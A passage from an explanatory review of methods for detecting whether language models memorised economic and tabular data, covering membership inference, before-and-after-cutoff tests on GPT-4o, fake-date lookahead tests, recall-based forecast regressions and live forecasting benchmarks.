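The rows of the "like" version are artificial, so a model can't have memorised them. Most of Llama-70B's advantage over random choice must therefore come from knowing which values are common. The extra 15 points on the real rows could come from memory or from ordinary knowledge, for example that doctors usually have degrees. The low scores on the other two versions don't show which, because swapping or coding the values makes both memory and ordinary knowledge useless.

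Silvestri and colleagues also compared the models with a rule that always picks the option with the most common values. No model did significantly better than this rule at filling in missing values on Adult, and only Qwen-32B did on the credit card table. They report that statistical knowledge of this kind doesn't fully explain the results on Titanic, so the evidence of contamination is stronger there. They acknowledge that beating random choice is the weakest form of evidence, but they still count it as contamination.

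The artificial dataset can't rule out ordinary knowledge as an explanation either, because its columns have no real-world meaning. A better control would be a new table on the same subject as an old one. Bordt and colleagues used one called ACS Income, which resembles Adult but contains survey data from 2022. If a model trained before those data appeared also chose 72% of the missing values correctly in ACS Income, its score on Adult would not be evidence of memorization.

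The multiple-choice test is not always more sensitive than the completion tests. It found no contamination on Iris for Mistral-7B, even though that model had recited 52 of 250 rows. Silvestri and colleagues say that their method can't prove a table was absent from training. The completion tests can't prove this either.

If models can pick out plausible rows, for whatever reason, someone who wants a benchmark that no model knows anything about has reason to worry. But exact completion of unpredictable rows is much better evidence that a model recalls individual cells. For example, a model that correctly continues a file of five-digit county populations has almost certainly seen those populations.

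### Judging exposure from a model's probabilities

*Membership inference* is the attempt to tell from a model's probabilities whether it saw a particular text in training. The simplest measure is the *loss*, which for a text of n tokens is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

A low loss means that the model predicted the text well, perhaps because the text was in its training data. Common phrases also have low loss, so several methods try to adjust for this.

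| Method | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Loss | The average surprise over all tokens |
| Min-K% | The average over the least probable tokens only, often the lowest 20% |
| Min-K%++ | The same, after comparing each token with the alternatives at that point |
| Zlib ratio | The loss divided by a measure of how much the text can be compressed |
| Reference ratio | The loss divided by another model's loss on the same text |

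Short numeric facts are a hard case. Suppose a 45-token sentence contains a three-digit price, and memorising the price raises the probability of each digit from 10% to 90%. The sentence's average loss per token falls by only about 0.15, because the probabilities of the other 42 tokens haven't changed. The model may also have learned the price from a table or a differently worded sentence without having seen the tester's sentence. A typical value will look more familiar than an unusual one whether or not the model has seen it. Comparing the true number with equally plausible ones in the same sentence, as Kotawala did with the invented series, avoids most of these problems.

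*MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested all five methods on financial text. It used 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies from 2019 to 2024, and seven open models with up to 7 billion parameters. The first version, from March 2026, reported that filtering out memorised forecasts greatly improved a trading strategy. The current version withdraws that claim, partly because Roy and colleagues had deducted trading costs from the rival strategies but not from their own.

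The current version also finds that the scores hardly detect memorisation. For each prompt, Roy and colleagues used AUC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the scores distinguished models whose training data extended past the prompt's date from models whose data ended earlier. The loss had an AUC of 0.99, mostly because typical losses differ between models. On prompts from their own training periods, GPT-2 had an average loss of about 5.1 and Qwen2.5-7B about 2.9, a difference many times larger than the effect of memorising a price. After the researchers adjusted for each model's usual scores, the AUC for all five methods fell to between 0.487 and 0.537.

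They also built a combined score that included how far each date was from the model's cutoff. It separated the two groups perfectly, but only because the cutoff defined the groups. A tester who labels texts by date therefore can't also use the date to detect memorisation.

The models may have memorised share prices despite these results. The example price prompt, "On January 15, 2021, AAPL stock closed at", stops before the price, so its score reflects how familiar the date and wording are to the model, not whether it can recall the price. Roy and colleagues also had no proof that any of the text was in the training data, since they only knew that the dates came before the cutoffs.

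*CheckMIABench* (2026) avoids the uncertainty about labels by using Pythia, a family of open models whose training order is public. It compares texts used before a certain point in training with texts from the same collection that came later. No method distinguished the two groups significantly better than chance on any model from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. But most of the earlier texts had appeared only once in training, and repeated texts may be easier to detect.

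Membership inference can work well on tables used for fine-tuning. In *Tab-MIA* (2025), some methods reached an AUC above 0.95 on tables that researchers had used to fine-tune open models. The researchers knew the exact tables and their format during training. A tester usually doesn't know how often or in what format a table appeared in a commercial model's pretraining data, and many providers don't reveal the token probabilities that these methods need.

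## Checking exposure by date

A tester who can't search a model's training data can ask the same question about values from before and after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model could have learned only the earlier values. If it gives those accurately and fails on the later ones, it probably learned the series in training. The method works on closed models and, unlike membership inference, needs no token probabilities. But the later values may also be easier or harder to guess than the earlier ones, which can hide or create a difference in accuracy.

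### GPT-4o before and after October 2023

The fullest comparison of this kind comes from Lopez-Lira and colleagues, who updated their paper in December 2025. They asked GPT-4o, whose training data ends in October 2023, for economic statistics and share prices from January 1990 onwards. The table gives GPT-4o's average error on questions it answered without supporting data.

| Value requested | Error before the cutoff | Error after the cutoff | Answers after the cutoff |
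|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, daily close | 0.61% | 16.87% | 292 |
| US unemployment rate | 0.03 points | 0.26 points | 17 |
| Monthly change in US jobs (before: from October 2014 only) | 0.00% | 97.44% | 17 |
| Month-end share price, smallest companies | 24.70% | 97.83% | 238 |
| Month-end share price, largest companies | 11.29% | 27.32% | 390 |
| S&P 500, monthly return | 3.36 points | 3.20 points | 12 |
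| Euro-area unemployment rate | 0.24 points | 0.11 points | 17 |

The jobs figures are the clearest evidence of recall. They swing widely from month to month, yet GPT-4o reproduced 108 of them with an average error that rounds to zero.

The later error in the S&P 500 result mostly measures how much share prices rose, although the result looks just as dramatic. Nearly all of GPT-4o's later answers were too low. The index closed at 4,288 at the end of September 2023 and near 5,950 at the end of February 2025, so someone who kept repeating the September level would have been about 19% too low on average. If the market had stayed flat, the same lack of knowledge would have produced a small error.

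The accuracy of the earlier answers is better evidence. Drawing straight lines between the month-end levels since 1990 would give an error of roughly 1.6% on a typical day, compared with 0.61% for GPT-4o. In a related test, GPT-4o's recall was much better for recent years. Its error averaged 1.39% for the 1990s and no more than 0.05% from 2009 onwards.

Unemployment changed little after the cutoff. Guessing September 2023's rate of 3.8% for the whole period would have given an error of about 0.2 points, slightly smaller than GPT-4o's. In the euro area, unemployment was so steady that GPT-4o's error was smaller after the cutoff than before it.

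GPT-4o's errors on monthly returns were also about the same size before and after the cutoff, but it gave the right direction for 85% of months before the cutoff and only 5 of 12 after it. A tester who looked only at error size would have concluded that the model remembered nothing about the market.

For share prices, the change in refusals is as informative as the change in error. GPT-4o declined fewer than 2% of questions about the smallest companies from 2014 to the cutoff, but 67% of those about later months. The 97.83% error therefore covers only the third of questions that it chose to answer. (Stock splits may also account for part of the earlier errors.)

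The prompts differed too. For dates after the cutoff, Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o that its training data ran to December 2025. This can't have given the model the missing values, but it may have made it more likely to invent them.

### When a close answer stops being evidence

A model's errors before and after its training cutoff can be similar if the question includes recent data. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the S&P 500's closing levels for the previous two days, its error on the index was 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. The model can't have remembered the later levels, but the index usually moves by less than 1% a day, so copying the previous day's level gives a close answer.

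Copying would have missed by about 0.75% a day in the earlier period and 0.6% in the calmer later one. GPT-4o therefore beat copying by about a third before the cutoff and did no better than copying afterwards. The difference between the periods is clearer in the direction of the day's change, which GPT-4o got right on 81% of days before the cutoff and 54% afterwards. The index rises on about 54% of days, so always answering "up" would have done as well as GPT-4o did after the cutoff.

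Even this evidence disappeared when the researchers asked GPT-4o to "forecast" the close instead of asking what it was. With the same two days of data, its error was 1.10% before the cutoff and 0.74% after it, and it got the direction right about half the time in both periods. GPT-4o had evidently stored information about these days, because it used it when asked directly for the close. It may have ignored that information when asked to forecast, or it may have imitated a forecaster who didn't know the answer.

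### Why past forecasts can't show skill

Lopez-Lira and colleagues use the same ambiguity to prove that nobody can measure a model's forecasting skill on periods covered by its training data. Suppose an economist wants to know what a model would have forecast in 2007 if its training data had ended that year. The economist can only question the model that was also trained on later data, perhaps with an instruction to ignore later events. The instruction changes the output but not the weights, so it may not have the same effect as removing the later data from training.

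The proof takes any answer the finished model might give, such as "growth will fall", and constructs two cases that both produce it. In one, a model trained only on data up to 2007 would also have forecast a fall, and in the other it would have forecast a rise. The economist sees the same output either way, so she can't tell which case is real. A wrong forecast is no more informative than a right one, because the model might give a wrong answer even if it learned the right one in training. Fine-tuning a model to forget later events doesn't help either, since this may only stop it from mentioning them.

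The proof is sound, but its conclusion that the output contains "zero information" follows from assuming nothing about how instructions work. Outside evidence, such as forecasts from a model trained only on text up to 2007, could make one explanation more plausible. The problem affects only tasks where later information could change the answer. Extracting a company's name from a 2007 article is safe, but a model trained on text about the 2008 crash may rate a 2007 article about house prices as more negative than it otherwise would.

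### Telling a model to forget

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested such instructions. When a background message stated that GPT-4o's knowledge ended in December 2010, the model still gave US growth for later quarters with an average error of 0.05 points. This is weak evidence that it ignores instructions, because nothing in the prompt told it to limit its answers to what was known by then. When the question explicitly asked it to use only knowledge up to 2010, GPT-4o refused to answer for most later quarters, and the answers it did give were off by about 0.6 points.

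The share index provides stronger evidence. When asked to pretend that its knowledge stopped at the end of 2015, GPT-4o gave daily closing levels for 2016 to 2023 with an average error of 0.03%, which is more accurate than any forecaster could be.

Removing names and dates from the text only partly hid its source. The researchers took the opening statements from companies' earnings calls, replaced names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders, and asked GPT-4o to identify the company. It named the right company for every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft, for 66% of calls by large companies and for 31% of calls by small ones. It usually couldn't also name the right quarter, but for Apple it did so 93% of the time.

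Single headlines revealed much less. Among the largest companies, GPT-4o named the right one 7.5% of the time. Random guessing would score 1.4%, but always naming the company with the most headlines would score 7.0%. When given a month of masked headlines at a time, GPT-4o identified 21% of companies before the cutoff and 29% after it, so it can recognise a company from general knowledge without having seen the headlines. Once it recognises the company, it may use what it remembers about later events.

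The evidence from *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that models use to represent a text's meaning, is less convincing. The researchers embedded phrases that named a statistic and a date but left out the value, then used the latest five years of values to fit a formula that predicts the value from the embedding. Its predictions of the next month's inflation correlated at 0.89 with the actual rate, compared with 0.33 for a five-year average. But embeddings of the date alone did almost as well, at 0.88. Neighbouring dates probably have similar embeddings, so the formula may simply have carried recent inflation forward. Repeating last month's rate would have been a fairer baseline than a five-year average.

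### Moving the forecast to 2030

Eliseev and Seleznev's fake date tests, first released in January 2026, test for *lookahead bias*, the use of information from after the date of a forecast. In the main test, one prompt might give figures for US growth, inflation and the interest rate dated November 2008, ask the model for a forecast one year ahead, and forbid it to use any other knowledge from after November 2005. The second prompt is identical but dates the figures to early 2030. Eliseev and Seleznev collected 100 answers to each prompt and checked whether the two sets had the same distribution.

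The same test was repeated for 80 quarters and three variables with Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All three models failed on every variable, even after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The differences were largest around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. When the November 2008 statistics carried their real date, the models' answers usually described the start of a recession. When the same numbers were dated 2030, the answers expressed more concern about inflation.

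Failing this test doesn't prove that a model knew the outcome. Kimi-K2 often mentioned events between 2005 and November 2008. This broke the rule in the prompt, but someone forecasting in November 2008 could legitimately have known about those events. Eliseev and Seleznev rarely found direct references to later events in the answers they read.

The other test moves the forbidden period forward so that it begins on the forecast date. Differences can then come from either lookahead bias or *context bias*, where the model has far more information about the background to a past date than it will have about a future one. All three models failed this test too. In one clear case of lookahead, Qwen3 cited the fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 in an answer based on statistics from August 2008.

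A model might also respond to dates for reasons unrelated to exposure. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev set the forbidden period to begin in August 2025 and compared forecasts for different future dates. These forecasts mostly differed from each other much less than the real and fake forecasts did, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month. For statistics from February 2025, Qwen3's sensitivity to dates was about as large as the effect they were looking for. A tester should therefore change only the year.

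### Testing whether recall improves forecasts

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tests whether a model forecasts better when it seems to remember the outcome. The study uses Llama-3.3-70B, whose training data ends in December 2023, and 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023.

First, they showed the model a headline and asked whether it was good, bad or neutral for the company's share price, scoring the answer as +1, −1 or 0. In a separate prompt, they gave only the company's name and the date of the next trading day, and asked whether the share price went up or down. The model could also answer "unknown". They then added the probabilities of "up" and "down" to get a recall score between 0 and 1. Finally, they fitted the formula

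next-day return = φ · forecast + η · recall + δ · (forecast × recall) + company and date effects

If δ is positive, the forecasts predict returns better where the recall score is high. The estimates were 0.141 for φ and 0.162 for δ, with a t-statistic of 3.64 for δ, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Each one-step increase in the forecast went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher where the recall score was 0, and 0.30 points higher where it was 1.

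One example is Kodak, whose shares rose by as much as 318% on 29 July 2020 after news of a government loan. Given only the company and the date, the model put the probability of "up" at about 0.9999.

Kodak is not typical. The recall score measures how readily the model picks a direction, whether or not it is right. On the half of company-days with the highest scores, an extra point of confidence in "up" over "down" went with an extra return of only 0.31 percentage points. The formula removes market-wide movements. If shares typically move by 2% to 3% on such days, this implies that the model was right about the remaining movement roughly 55% to 58% of the time, so many of its confident answers were probably guesses.

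Volatility could also produce a positive δ without any memory, because an equally good forecast yields a larger percentage return when prices move more. The average recall score was highest in 2020, at about 0.88, when share prices were swinging widely. Dividing each return by the share's usual daily movement would help separate the effect of volatility from recall.

Gao and colleagues found no significant δ for 2024, after the training data ended, and regard this as confirmation. But the recall score was below 0.0001 for every company and day that year, so there was almost no variation from which to estimate δ. The headline forecasts predicted returns better in 2024 than before, at 0.44 points per step compared with 0.21. Memory can't explain that improvement, so such estimates can vary this much between periods for other reasons.

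Repeating the test with forecasts of companies' capital spending based on earnings calls gave a positive δ that was only just significant, with a t-statistic of 2.01. The collapse in the recall score at the cutoff is probably the most useful result for a recall test, although it may partly reflect the model having learned to answer "unknown" for recent dates.

### Forecasts made before the answer exists

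Live tests avoid the problem by collecting a model's forecast before anyone publishes the true figure. Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026), in *ChatMacro*, asked ChatGPT for real-time forecasts of US inflation. These were largely inaccurate and out of date, even though ChatGPT's simulated forecasts for past periods were about as good as existing benchmarks. Memorization of past inflation figures could explain the gap, but so could context bias, if ChatGPT had more information about the background to those periods.

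Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) obtained better live results in *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* In their benchmark, LiveMacroEval, models search the web and estimate 16 US indicators every hour until the official release. The first evaluation covered figures for November 2025 to March 2026 and used four models that are now old, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main score weights each indicator by how strongly the stock market usually reacts to it. A score of 0 matches the consensus of professional economists surveyed by Bloomberg, and 1 is the maximum. GPT-5 scored 0.004, effectively a tie, and the other three scored below zero.

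The models beat the consensus on production and housing but did worse on consumer demand and inflation. In a later round, from July to August 2026, a team of agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.020, while the same model working alone scored −0.080.

Access to current news may explain why these models did better than ChatGPT. When Zhao and colleagues let the models keep estimating after a figure was released, the estimates quickly moved to that figure, so the benchmark has to stop before the release. Because the models can search, the scores measure forecasting rather than what the models remember from training. The hundreds of thousands of hourly estimates also concern only about 80 published figures, so the evidence is thinner than the number of estimates suggests.

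### Blurred cutoffs and small samples

A before-and-after comparison needs a clear dividing line, and a stated cutoff may not provide one. Eliseev and Seleznev avoid the term "cutoff" because it often fails to mark where a model's knowledge ends, and they prefer dates after the model's release. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o each day's front-page headlines from the Wall Street Journal, about nine at a time, without the date. It named the exact day 47% of the time for headlines from before the cutoff and 7.9% of the time for later ones. It may have dated some later headlines correctly because they mentioned an election or a holiday, or because its training data ran past the official cutoff.

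Accuracy can also start to fall before the cutoff, because recent figures have had less time to appear in text. By late September 2023, the unemployment rate for January 2015 had appeared in eight years of articles and tables, while the rate for August 2023 had been public for only a few weeks. A tester should therefore plot accuracy month by month and leave a gap of several months on each side of the cutoff.

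Small samples are a problem for any test that scores answers as right or wrong. If a model is right with probability *p* after the cutoff and the tester has *n* later questions and many more earlier ones, the uncertainty in the gap is about

standard error ≈ √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 17 monthly figures and a *p* of 0.5, the standard error is 12 percentage points. A gap must be about 2.5 times the standard error, or 30 points, to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% level. Detecting a gap of 10 points would take about 155 later figures, or nearly 13 years of a monthly series. Finding no significant difference in a short period after the cutoff therefore doesn't rule out that memory contributed to a model's earlier success.

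Exact recall is easier to detect. If a model correctly gives 95% of unpredictable figures from before its cutoff and none of 17 from after it, luck can't explain the difference. Tables of companies or counties also provide thousands of new cells a year, though these are not fully independent because a recession or boom affects many of them at once.

### Models trained only on older text

A date-limited model is trained only on text up to a set year. Testers can use one to compare two models on the same figures instead of testing one model on different figures, which removes the effect of changes in the economy. Ideally, the two models have the same size and training method but different end dates. In the invented results below, a tester asked two such models for exact monthly statistics.

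| Year of the statistics | Model trained on text to 2012 | Model trained on text to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 60% right | 62% right |
| 2014 | 8% right | 55% right |
| 2018 | 7% right | 8% right |

The two models score about the same as each other on the 2010 figures, which both could have learned, and on the 2018 figures, which neither could. They differ only on the 2014 figures, so the newer model must have learned those from text published after 2012. The tester can also use the older model's 8% as the guessing rate for 2014. Comparing successive versions of a commercial model is a rougher test, because they usually differ in size and training as well.

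Date-limited models such as ChronoGPT are still far smaller than leading models, as Eliseev and Seleznev point out, so they may also be worse at guessing. Gao and colleagues describe a larger date-limited model from 2026, with 4 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens filtered by date. The date filter can also let later information through, because a web page that first appeared in 2011 may include figures added in 2015.
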